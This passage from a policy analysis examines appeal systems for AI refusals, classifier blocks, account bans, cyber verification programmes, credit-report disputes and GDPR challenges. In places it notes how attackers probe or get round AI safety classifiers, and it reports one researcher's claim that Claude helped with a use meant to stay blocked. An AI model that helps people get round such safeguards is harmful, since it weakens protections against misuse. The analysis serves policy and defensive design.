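5. If the person wins, the service clears the penalty from their record, reviews everything it closed without reading and extends any deadline they missed.

Loren notes that countries which cut off repeat infringers' internet access gave them due process protections first. People accused of abusing an appeal system need similar protection, particularly when the platform that suspends them also made the decision they were contesting.

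EU users can also take the original dispute to an out-of-court body or a court without using the platform's internal system, so a suspended complainant still has another route. However, it often doesn't lead to a remedy. In the first half of 2025, Google reported carrying out none of the out-of-court decisions that went against it on the merits.

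## Appeals against AI refusals and account bans

An EU user who loses an appeal to a social media platform can take the dispute to an out-of-court body. People who disagree with an AI company's refusal often can't, because the Digital Services Act covers only part of what these companies offer. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), only some features of its chat service, Claude.ai, fall under the Act. For everything else, users mostly depend on the company to review its own decision.

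### Refusals, blocks and bans

An AI model can refuse a request in conversation. A classifier block comes from a separate detection system, which stops the request or passes it to a weaker model. An account ban shuts the user out altogether.

A formal appeal makes little sense for a single refusal in conversation, since the user can rephrase the request or add context and get a new answer within seconds. Refusals of harmless requests also seem uncommon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports very low rates in tests of Claude Fable 5, which the company released to the public in June 2026.

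Classifier blocks are a bigger problem for honest users, because Anthropic made Fable 5's blocking safeguards "intentionally broad". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises against using the model for professional biology research for now. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

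After most blocks, Anthropic's apps send the request to one of its Opus models and tell the user which model answered. The user can edit the message and try again, or report a mistake through "Send feedback". These reports help Anthropic adjust its classifiers, but the company doesn't promise a ruling on each one. Customers who use the model through its programming interface (API) got a more formal option in June, when Anthropic pointed them to an appeal form. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces the announcement.

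OpenAI also distinguishes blocks by its systems from refusals by the model. It tells members of its security access programme to contact Support with the exact message and a brief description of the task if it unexpectedly blocks clearly defensive work.

Bans have the clearest appeal procedures. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in and fill out a form for the company's Safeguards team. Users who have only received a warning can send an email, and members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can click a button to request a review. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its account warning emails and has a separate form for people who can't open them.

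Two users complained on Google's developer forum about the appeal process for suspensions from Antigravity, the company's AI programming tool. One wrote in *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal* that the appeal form offered only a checkbox, with no space to explain. The other wrote in *Appeal Request* that they had filed the form on 8 April and were still waiting for news. Two complaints don't show how Google treats most appeals. But if the form has no space for an explanation, a reviewer learns from the appeal only that the user disagrees.

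### Why the copyright lessons carry over only in part

If an AI company wrongly reverses a refusal, it can't take back instructions that the user has already read, whereas YouTube can take a wrongly restored pirated film down again the next day.

The rule for interim status still works for AI answers if *H* and *L* stand for total harm and loss instead of daily amounts. Suppose 1% of the people who ask a question intend harm. Refusing an honest person causes a loss of 1, and answering a malicious one causes a harm of 50. The expected harm from answering is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, and the expected loss from refusing is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the model should answer. If the harm is 1,000, the expected harm from answering rises to 10, and the model should refuse even though 99% of the people asking are honest.

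Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives a similar reason for accepting mistaken blocks in biology, where it says misuse could be catastrophic. Passing a blocked request to a weaker model reduces the loss to honest users because they still get some help. *H* should include only the harm the answer adds, which is small for facts found in any textbook.

Reviewers also have less to check. They can ask a record label whether it issued a licence, but they can't verify a purpose someone typed into a chat. A criminal can write the same sentence as a security tester who has permission to attack a network.

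For the same reason, a model shouldn't judge appeals against its own refusals. People sometimes argue with a model over several messages, adding claims about who they are or why they need the answer. An explanation can reasonably change the model's decision when the request was ambiguous and a mistake would do little harm. For dangerous requests, the decision should depend on something the user can't simply assert, such as a verified status on the account.

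Giving detailed reasons is riskier here too, because an attacker who learns exactly which detail triggered a weapons classifier knows what to change. Naming only the general category is a reasonable compromise. Fable 5's API does this when it blocks a request, so a biologist can learn that a biology classifier blocked it and apply for the right access programme.

Anthropic also makes it more expensive to probe some of its classifiers. It charges for requests it blocks before the model writes anything, if the block concerns biology, building frontier AI models, or distillation (training another model on Claude's output). It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that its classifiers make the fewest mistakes in these areas. Honest users also pay for mistaken blocks, so Anthropic should refund the charge when it confirms a mistake.

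Account bans are closer to copyright removals, because a company can close a wrongly restored account again. It can't take back what the user obtained in the meantime, but it can reduce that risk by applying stricter classifiers to doubtful accounts for the first few weeks after restoring them.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

Users can't appeal a decision they don't know about. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its 319-page system card disclosed that, as a safeguard, Anthropic would deliberately weaken some answers without telling the user. This applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them.

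The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *10th June 2026*, quotes Anthropic's original description of Fable 5's hidden safeguard, wording that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic would change the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or adjust some of its parameters, without switching to another model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes the hidden safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, but Anthropic only introduced that switch afterwards.

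*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Sharon Goldman, Fortune, 2026) includes objections from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage".

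Anthropic changed course the next day. It said that Fable 5 would visibly pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and that API customers would receive a reason. Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time (quoted in Willison, 2026, *11th June 2026*). It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

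Hiding a safeguard prevents attackers from telling which of their attempts it caught, but the company also gets fewer reports of errors, because users don't report mistakes they can't see. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day and weakens 0.03% of the answers, a tenth of them by mistake. Every day, 3,000 honest requests would get a weakened answer, and the company might not receive any complaints. Its staff could check a sample of the flagged requests, but the people affected couldn't ask for a check, and some might rely on the weakened answers in their work.

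Anthropic warned that keeping the safeguard hard to evade once it was visible would also mean more false positives for honest users while the company improved its classifiers. Most users are still better off with a visible block than a hidden limit, because they know the block happened and can take the question elsewhere and report the mistake.

Some critics objected to the rule itself, which an appeal can't change. Willison wanted Anthropic to stop refusing such requests altogether. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Anthropic kept the restriction because its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models and because it didn't want to help foreign adversaries catch up in AI. A researcher can use an appeal to argue that a request has nothing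 to do with frontier models, but not to argue that Anthropic should help with such models.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The main alternative to appealing each block is verified access, in which the company checks an identified user once and then lifts some of the blocks on their account. YouTube similarly reserves its strongest copyright tools for claimants it has vetted.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from July 2026, divides blocked cybersecurity work into two groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, have almost no legitimate purpose. Dual uses, such as building tools to test a network's defences, serve both defenders and attackers. Verification was meant to lift the blocks only on dual uses.

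The programme had a single level of access until October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now sets out three.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity or business registration, and a description of the work |
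| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and building the tools for this | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Proof of security testing work, and controls such as background checks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Proof of authority to test such systems, reviewed together with the US government |

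A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted report or client reference from the past year. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

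No tier permits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also refuses any request with a stated malicious purpose. Because a careful attacker won't state one, it requires members to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations.

Approval covers only a member's own security work. A firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs separate permission, and Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. These limits matter because vetting a firm provides little information about its clients. MediaMuv, for example, used a trusted intermediary to claim other people's songs.

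Members can still run into mistaken blocks. In an approval email of September 2026, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), the company tells the new member to take these steps:

1. Confirm that the account belongs to the approved organisation.
2. Confirm that the work is a permitted dual use.
3. Send the details through a false-positive form, so that staff can review that specific block.

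This is an ordinary appeal, but only verified members can file one. Reviewers therefore have far fewer cases to read, and they know who is appealing.

Applicants whom Anthropic rejects have a less clear way to appeal. The July help page had an "Appeals" section, which acknowledged that Anthropic would sometimes decline eligible people by mistake and linked to a form. Anthropic now tells rejected applicants on that page that they can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Reapplying may work as well as an appeal for an honest applicant, but nobody has to decide whether the first decision was wrong. Anthropic could learn how often it rejects eligible people by having different staff recheck a sample of its rejections.

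The programme handles interim status well. An organisation that applies for a higher tier and already qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its own programme earlier in 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledged that the company's safeguards might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to offer such tools more widely with Anthropic's decision to limit its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations. The companies' access policies have since become more similar, and Anthropic now includes newer Mythos models even in Defense Access.

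OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks, while Daybreak Red covers advanced, authorised security assessments. Individuals can apply only for Blue, which gives them fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, keeps its standard safeguards except for organisations with Red.

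Individual members need a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key for logging in. Anthropic is also tightening its login rules for Defense Access in December. A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Without strong login security, an attacker could steal a verified account instead of trying to pass the checks.

OpenAI's appeal route is weaker than Anthropic's. Someone who fails verification can try again only if the system offers another attempt. OpenAI says Support can't override the decision or give details of the checks. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder for a forger to beat, but an honest applicant can't tell whether the problem was a blurry photo or a misspelled name. OpenAI could at least say whether the problem was the document, the account or the person's eligibility.

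In a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reported retrying verification four or five times because the page prompted them to try again. Someone had replied that verification did not support retries or appeals. The user may have misread a final rejection as a technical fault, but clearer wording would have prevented that.

OpenAI has also removed access because of its own mistake. After correcting a fault in its verification process, it withdrew Daybreak Blue from the affected individuals, apologised and asked them to reapply under current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. If the fault had let unverified people in, OpenAI had good reason to act quickly. But it could have reviewed their new applications first and let members with no sign of misuse keep some of their access for a few days.

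### Researchers without an employer or a public record

Both companies close their higher tiers to individuals, which affects independent security testers most. A freelancer can get help analysing malware, but not with the authorised attacks on clients' systems that may be most of their work. Even the route for small firms requires a registered business and two certified testers.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton (2026) reports that he got into Anthropic's programme in April, within days of applying, and thought its checks weren't very robust. He also reports that Claude helped with a use that was supposed to stay blocked. This is one person's account from before the October changes, and it doesn't show how often Anthropic rejected people without an employer or a public record.

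In *Cyber blocks*, a user of the programming tool Cursor reported that Anthropic told them to request access through Cursor, which replied that it was still working on access and would offer it to large customers first. Anthropic's programme now has a route for such tools, but the route still depends on the tool's maker taking part.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company may turn down an organisation if it can't confirm who the organisation is or what it does. Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or force the organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Being unable to confirm identity or activities is an even stronger reason to turn down an unknown individual, who has no employer to supervise the work or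 answer for it.

These reasons for caution are sensible, but acting on them favours people who are already established. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies decide who gets the most advanced security tools and make money from selective access. A company in that position could favour large customers without meaning to. Publishing separate approval rates for individuals, small firms and large firms would help outsiders notice if this happened.

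AI companies could also let someone else vouch for an unknown researcher. A software maker that pays people to find flaws in its products could confirm that a named person has permission to test a particular system until a certain date. The AI company would lift the relevant blocks for that job only, which would limit the damage if the researcher turned out to be dishonest. Several such jobs could later count towards broader access. Some software makers might refuse to take part, because they would have to answer for the people they endorse.

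Verified access offers less to people working alone outside cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar programme for the life sciences, which is for organisations doing legitimate research. A stricter rule makes sense there because identity checks do less good where one mistake could help someone make a biological weapon.

### What Anthropic's ban figures show

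Anthropic publishes the numbers of accounts it bans, appeals it receives and bans it overturns. The last two columns in the table are calculated from those numbers.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
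| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The third comes from a later Anthropic report, and the last from *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months, but overturned about 25 times as many bans. A rapid expansion of automated enforcement may have caught more honest users. Anthropic may also have become more willing to give people a second chance, or AI may have helped people write more persuasive appeals. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations hold, because Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by the reason for the ban or say how many of the restored accounts it later banned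 again.

The last column isn't quite an overturn rate because it divides by all appeals received, not just those Anthropic had decided. Anthropic's help page warns of slower replies than usual, so there may be a backlog. If 100,000 of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided at the end of June, the overturn rate would be about 14%.

The number of wrongful bans is even harder to estimate. If Anthropic overturned bans only when they were wrong, there were at least 42,000 wrongful ones, or 0.4% of the total. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there would be about 1.2 million. That is probably far too high, because spammers with thousands of accounts have little reason to appeal each ban. Reviewing a random sample of unappealed bans would give a much better estimate.

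One ban can also affect many people. When Anthropic suspended Belo, a financial technology company, employees lost access to more than 60 accounts, along with their work and past conversations. Belo's chief technology officer said that Anthropic hadn't named the rule Belo had supposedly broken and that the only way to appeal was a Google Form, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Reinstates Belo After 15-Hour Claude Lockout Flagged as False Positive*. Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours.

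Unless there is a serious danger, a company should suspend only the flagged account while a person checks whether the rest of the organisation is involved. Letting users export their data makes a mistaken ban less harmful. Anthropic now lets banned users do this themselves, although it may restrict what they can export depending on the violation.

### How many times to let people try

Suppose an AI company receives 10,000 appeals against bans, 200 of them from attackers. Reviewers approve 80% of the honest appeals and 10% of the attackers'. They restore the accounts of 7,840 honest users and 20 attackers, and leave 1,960 honest users banned.

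Allowing another attempt helps those 1,960 people, but it also helps the 180 attackers who failed. If each attempt is independent, an attacker's chance of getting in within five tries is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

| Attempts allowed | Honest users restored | Attackers let in | Extra honest users per extra attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,840 | 20 | – |
| 2 | 9,408 | 38 | 87 |
| 3 | 9,722 | 54 | 19 |
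| 4 | 9,784 | 69 | 4 |
| 5 | 9,797 | 82 | 1 |

The second attempt restores 87 honest users for each attacker it lets in, but the fifth restores only about one. If the company considers letting in one attacker as bad as keeping out 50 honest users, it should allow two attempts. If it considers letting in one attacker as bad as keeping out ten honest users, it should allow three. For access to dangerous biology, where one attacker could do enormous harm, even two attempts may be too many.

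Later attempts are likely to go worse than the table suggests. An honest researcher rejected for having no public record will probably fail again for the same reason, while attackers can learn from each rejection. If their chance of success rises from 10% on the first attempt to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% on the next four, about 136 of the 200 get in.

Waiting periods don't solve this problem. Under Anthropic's seven-day rule for access applications, someone could make five attempts in 28 days, not counting review time. Limiting the number of attempts helps more, as long as the limit applies to the verified person or organisation rather than each account.

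Allowing only one appeal is too strict for ordinary bans, especially if the first review was careless. In the OpenAI forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter complained that the company had banned them for pasting in the résumés of security specialists. OpenAI rejected the appeal with what the recruiter took to be a standard message, and said it would consider no more requests. Only OpenAI can tell whether the ban was a mistake, but a second reviewer could have settled the question by reading the résumés.

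For most bans, a company should allow two appeals and send the second to a different reviewer. That reviewer should judge the evidence first and then compare the two appeals, because an attacker may have changed their story. If both appeals fail, the company should reopen the case only for new evidence it can check at the source, such as confirmation from the user's employer or the owner of the system the user was testing.

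## Appeals against automated decisions about people

Someone banned from one AI service can often switch to another, but someone whose credit report lists another person's debt can't easily avoid the error, because many lenders and landlords rely on the same three credit bureaus. The law often gives people a right to contest decisions about credit, benefits, work and insurance. An organisation that receives junk challenges to these decisions therefore has to separate them from the valid ones rather than close the channel.

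### The right to contest

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

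Lenders can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a clerk approve a computer's score. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The United States has separate laws for different kinds of decision. Under the Affordable Care Act, most patients whose health insurer refuses coverage can appeal to the insurer and then to an independent reviewer. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments. Because payments continue until the hearing, someone with no case can get a few more weeks of money by asking for one. Allowing those extra payments is usually better than leaving an eligible family without food while it waits.

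A right to contest a decision is of little use if the reviewer doesn't check the disputed facts. In *Promoting Access to Credit for Everyday Americans*, Wu (2026) describes an Uber driver in Alaska who lost her account because a background-check company, SambaSafety, wrongly reported that her driving licence had been withdrawn. She disputed the report twice and enclosed a copy of her valid licence, but SambaSafety never contacted the state's motor vehicle department. She lost 13 months of income, and a jury later awarded her damages. Wu works for the National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for low-income consumers.

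### Account suspensions and content removals

Regulators and platforms disagree about whether Article 22 covers online moderation. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, adopted draft guidelines on the question. According to Google's *Response to the EDPB on the draft Guidelines 03/2025* (2025), the draft indicates that automatically removing illegal content or suspending an account could sometimes fall under Article 22.

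Google calls this reading unreasonably broad and points out that the Digital Services Act expressly allows automated moderation. Google has more at stake than the cost of appeals, because Article 22 restricts the original decision as well as the review. A platform would need a contract, consent or a law to justify each automated removal the article covered.

Google's objection is strongest for minor removals, such as a deleted comment. It is weaker for an account someone uses to sell goods or find work, because losing it can be much like losing a job. The draft's qualification, "in certain circumstances", allows for this distinction.

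The practical difference is limited on social media, since the Digital Services Act already requires qualified staff to supervise complaints. It could matter more to users of AI services that fall outside that Act. If a classifier alone banned a freelancer in the EU whose business depended on the account, Article 22(3) of the GDPR could entitle the freelancer to a human review.

### How a credit-report dispute works

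The three big American credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, compile people's payment histories from lenders and debt collectors, known as furnishers. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a dispute goes through these steps:

1. The consumer tells the bureau which entry is wrong and can attach evidence.
2. The bureau passes the dispute to the furnisher within five business days.
3. The furnisher investigates and reports back.
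4. The bureau completes its own reasonable investigation within 30 days, or 45 if the consumer sends more information along the way.
5. The bureau corrects or deletes anything that is inaccurate or that it can't verify, and tells the consumer the result.

A bureau can stop early if it reasonably determines that the dispute is frivolous or irrelevant, for example because the consumer hasn't given enough information. It then has five business days to tell the consumer why and what information is missing. This is a good rule in principle, because an honest person can fix the problem and try again.

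Consumers can also complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that forwards complaints to companies and publishes data on their responses but doesn't decide who is right.

Many disputes have merit. Wu cites a Federal Trade Commission finding, reported in 2012, that one in five consumers had a verified error in a credit report and one in twenty had an error serious enough to make credit more expensive or unavailable.

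### Mass disputes of accurate debts

Step 5 is the weak point because a bureau must delete even an accurate entry if nobody verifies it in time. Like a default decision against a platform, this rule protects people from poor record-keeping but also rewards some who have no case. Credit-repair firms charge customers to challenge negative entries. An expert quoted in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* said these firms often use automated systems to dispute any negative item, hoping to overwhelm investigators and get accurate entries removed.

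Suppose a firm spends $1 on each dispute, furnishers miss the deadline 5% of the time, and clients pay $100 per deletion. Sending 10,000 disputes costs $10,000 and brings in $50,000, even if every debt is genuine.

From 2019 to 2021, TransUnion deleted about a quarter of disputed items and Equifax about 5%, according to figures that Clyburn (2022), then chair of a House subcommittee, sent to the CFPB. Nobody knows how many of the deleted items were accurate, but rates like these give firms a reason to dispute everything.

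Complaints to the CFPB have roughly doubled each year since 2023. The table combines totals from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) with Wu's figures for credit reporting.

| Year | All complaints | Credit or consumer reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.66 million | 1.3 million |
| 2024 | 3.19 million | 2.7 million |
| 2025 | 6.64 million | 5.8 million |

These figures are counts of complaints, not people, and a consumer can file four complaints in one session by complaining about four companies. The CFPB blames credit-repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools for much of the growth, but it doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

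Companies' own labels are not a reliable measure of how much abuse there is. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB for suspected fraud, and one credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of these. Consumers can easily send the same complaint to all three bureaus, so one bureau probably didn't receive nearly all the fraud. It probably used a looser test or a different label than the others did.

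Wu argues that only 10% of credit reporting complaints were flagged as possibly coming from unauthorised third parties, but that figure covers every kind of administrative response, including suspected fraud. Companies returned 63,200 complaints on third-party grounds, or about 1% of those the CFPB sent them. This low share doesn't refute the industry's claim of widespread misuse, because a credit-repair firm can file in a customer's name without the company noticing.

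### Valid disputes that bureaus threw out

Clyburn reported that the bureaus had discarded at least 13.8 million disputes without investigation between 2019 and 2021. The total includes an estimate for Equifax and excludes Experian, which kept no count. The bureaus discarded them because they suspected unauthorised third parties had sent them, not because they had found them frivolous. They relied on Federal Trade Commission guidance that they needn't investigate such disputes.

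The credit bureaus' evidence was often flimsy. Experian looked for similar ink, fonts and wording, and TransUnion's staff guide listed envelopes of the same size and colour. Equifax didn't reply to mail it had classed this way, so an honest consumer might never learn that proof of identity would help.

Complaints can have similar wording because people used the same help. The CFPB publishes sample letters for consumers, and it found that the credit bureaus had dismissed legitimate complaints that used these letters. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that the CFPB also raised the problem of complaints drafted with ChatGPT, since the bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases.

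An invented example shows why this filter gets worse as abusers adapt. A bureau receives 600 mass-produced disputes and 100 honest ones based on a government template. Its filter discards 540 of the mass-produced disputes and all the honest ones, so 16% of the disputes it discards are honest. The credit-repair firms then use AI to vary their wording, and the filter discards only 60 of their disputes. It still discards all 100 honest ones, which are now 63% of the total discarded.

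Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report. She sent TransUnion a dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she didn't owe the money. TransUnion rejected it with a postcard saying it didn't believe the dispute came from her, according to ProPublica (2026). The company could have asked her to confirm the dispute through contact details already on file, which would have cost little and kept out anyone filing without her knowledge.

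ProPublica also found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of CFPB complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. The credit bureaus say many complaints are illegitimate, and a surge in such complaints could explain part of the fall. So could differences in how companies define relief, which the CFPB says have occurred. But Equifax, which had just agreed to a legally binding settlement over its dispute handling, showed no similar decline, which suggests that regulatory pressure mattered too.

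### Who decides that a complaint is abusive

In February 2026 the CFPB began warning people not to complain to it about a credit report until they had disputed the error with the credit bureau. According to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*, they must have sent the dispute more than 45 days earlier, it must no longer be pending, and they must attest that they sent it. The CFPB has since added two-factor authentication for online accounts and is considering a way for companies to return complaints from people who did not dispute the error first.

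The National Consumer Law Center objects that this friction could deter people with legitimate grievances, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026). Asking people to go to the credit bureau first is reasonable because it gives the bureau a chance to correct the mistake, but proving that they did so is harder. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) reports that about 90% of consumers say they had already disputed the error, while Equifax confirms this for only about 37% and TransUnion for about 30%.

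Much of the gap probably comes from how the other two bureaus keep or search their records, since Experian's confirmation rate has matched or exceeded the consumers' rate since 2024. Some consumers may also be lying or confused. If Equifax could reject any complaint that lacked a matching record, it might turn away more than half of the people who complained. Giving each dispute a receipt number would solve most of this problem if the bureau had to accept the number as proof.

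A bill before Congress, H.R. 7588, would go further by letting a company close a complaint it considers frivolous, duplicative or fraudulent, so the company would be judging a complaint against itself. A safer rule would let the company flag the complaint but leave the decision to CFPB staff, who could check a sample and withdraw the option from companies that misuse it.

### The GDPR's test for abusive requests

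Under Article 12(5) of the GDPR, an organisation can refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, or charge a reasonable fee for it, but it must be able to show that the request meets that description. The exception covers challenges to automated decisions as well as requests for a copy of one's data.

The EU Court of Justice considered the same wording in January 2025, in a case about complaints to regulators (C-416/23). Someone had sent the Austrian data protection authority 77 similar complaints in about 20 months. The Court held that the number alone didn't make the complaints excessive and that the authority had to show an abusive intention. A person can have many valid complaints if many companies mishandle their data.

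In March 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* that even a person's first request for their own data can be excessive. A man had subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data 13 days later. The optician refused, citing public reports that he did this to many companies and then claimed compensation. The Court held that the optician could refuse only if it proved that he made the request to create grounds for a claim, not to check how it used his data. His requests to other companies could count as evidence. HSF Kramer's *When does a first DSAR become excessive* lists the time between giving the data and asking for it as another relevant circumstance.

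The Court also made the tactic less profitable. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case-Law Digest March 2026* (2026), people can claim compensation when a company wrongly refuses them access to their data, but they must show that they suffered real damage and that their own conduct wasn't the main cause. Someone who hands over data just to set up a claim therefore gets nothing. This deters professional claimants without making requests harder for anyone else.

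Proving intent is still difficult for a small firm that sees only one request. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a lower standard as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive. It could also refuse an access request from someone who abused the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data.

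The lower standard of proof would help firms like the optician. The wording about purposes is riskier, because a driver dismissed by an algorithm may want the data to challenge the dismissal, and a company might call that legitimate purpose improper.

### Takedown procedures as a model

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulating AI systems as a whole. They use copyright takedowns as one model. Urban knew that model's faults because she also led the study of takedown notices that found so many questionable requests.

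Kaminski and Urban compare procedures by how precisely the law fixes the steps and whether it also gives people substantive rights. Article 22(3) gives no detailed steps for contesting a decision, while Section 512 specifies what each document must contain and how long each side has to act. Detailed steps are easier to follow without a lawyer, and a company can't satisfy them with a vague promise to look again.

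But the takedown model depends on a rival claimant. After a counter-notice, the claimant must sue or the host restores the material, so the host stays largely neutral. When a bank's software refuses a loan, there is no rival claimant, and the bank is both a party to the dispute and its judge. If the bank had to reverse any refusal it didn't review within ten days of a challenge, a fraudster could file more challenges than the bank could review in time and collect loans on the rest.

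Credit reports are closer to the takedown model because the furnisher acts somewhat like a claimant. But a furnisher can defend an entry by repeating its own records, which costs far less than filing a lawsuit. A furnisher is therefore more likely to miss the deadline because it is disorganised than because its entry is wrong.

For decisions without a rival claimant, the deadline should force the organisation to produce its evidence and have a new person decide. Automatic reversal makes sense only where the organisation can undo it later. Under US law on credit card billing errors, for example, customers can withhold a disputed amount during the investigation but must pay it if they turn out to owe it.

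The parts of a counter-notice that frighten honest users are mostly unnecessary in these appeals. A rejected borrower has no opponent who needs their home address or their consent to be sued. The organisation does need to verify the borrower's identity, and it should check disputed facts with an employer, a lender or a licensing office.

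## Checking whether a channel is being gamed

An organisation can check identities and documents carefully and still not know whether people are gaming its appeals. The overturn rate, which many organisations use to judge their channel, doesn't measure how often first decisions are wrong or how many appeals are dishonest.

### What an overturn rate measures

The overturn rate depends heavily on who appeals. Google reports that users in the EU appealed fewer than 0.07% of Google Shopping's automated moderation actions in the first half of 2025, and that it overturned 71% of the appeals it closed. The mistakes it found therefore came to less than 0.05% of all actions. The true error rate could be much higher, because these figures leave out mistakes that nobody appealed, but the 71% can't be used to estimate it.

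When people rechecked a random sample of users' contributions to Google Maps, they found that the automated decisions were wrong 12% of the time. When users complained about a decision and Google ruled on the complaint, it reversed the decision 61% of the time. The two figures don't cover quite the same decisions, since the sample includes posts that Google left up, but most of the gap is probably because people appeal when they have a good case.

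A low figure can mislead too. Google also reports that appeals changed only 0.26% of its fully automated removals of allegedly defamatory local reviews. Someone whose short restaurant review is removed has little reason to appeal, so this figure could stay low even if businesses were getting honest reviews removed in bulk.

The reversal rate also depends on what counts as a reversal. Google puts a complaint in a separate category if the user has fixed the violation. A marketplace that counted such cases as reversals would report a higher rate without having made more mistakes. An out-of-court body that issues default decisions also adds reversals that nobody judged on the merits.

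The overturn rate is an even worse measure of abuse. Suppose two services each receive 1,000 appeals and grant 400, for an overturn rate of 40%. The first restores 400 wronged users, while the second restores 250 wronged users and 150 fraudsters with forged invoices. Rejected spam lowers the rate and successful fraud raises it, so a channel with both problems can look normal.

### Complaint figures in the EU

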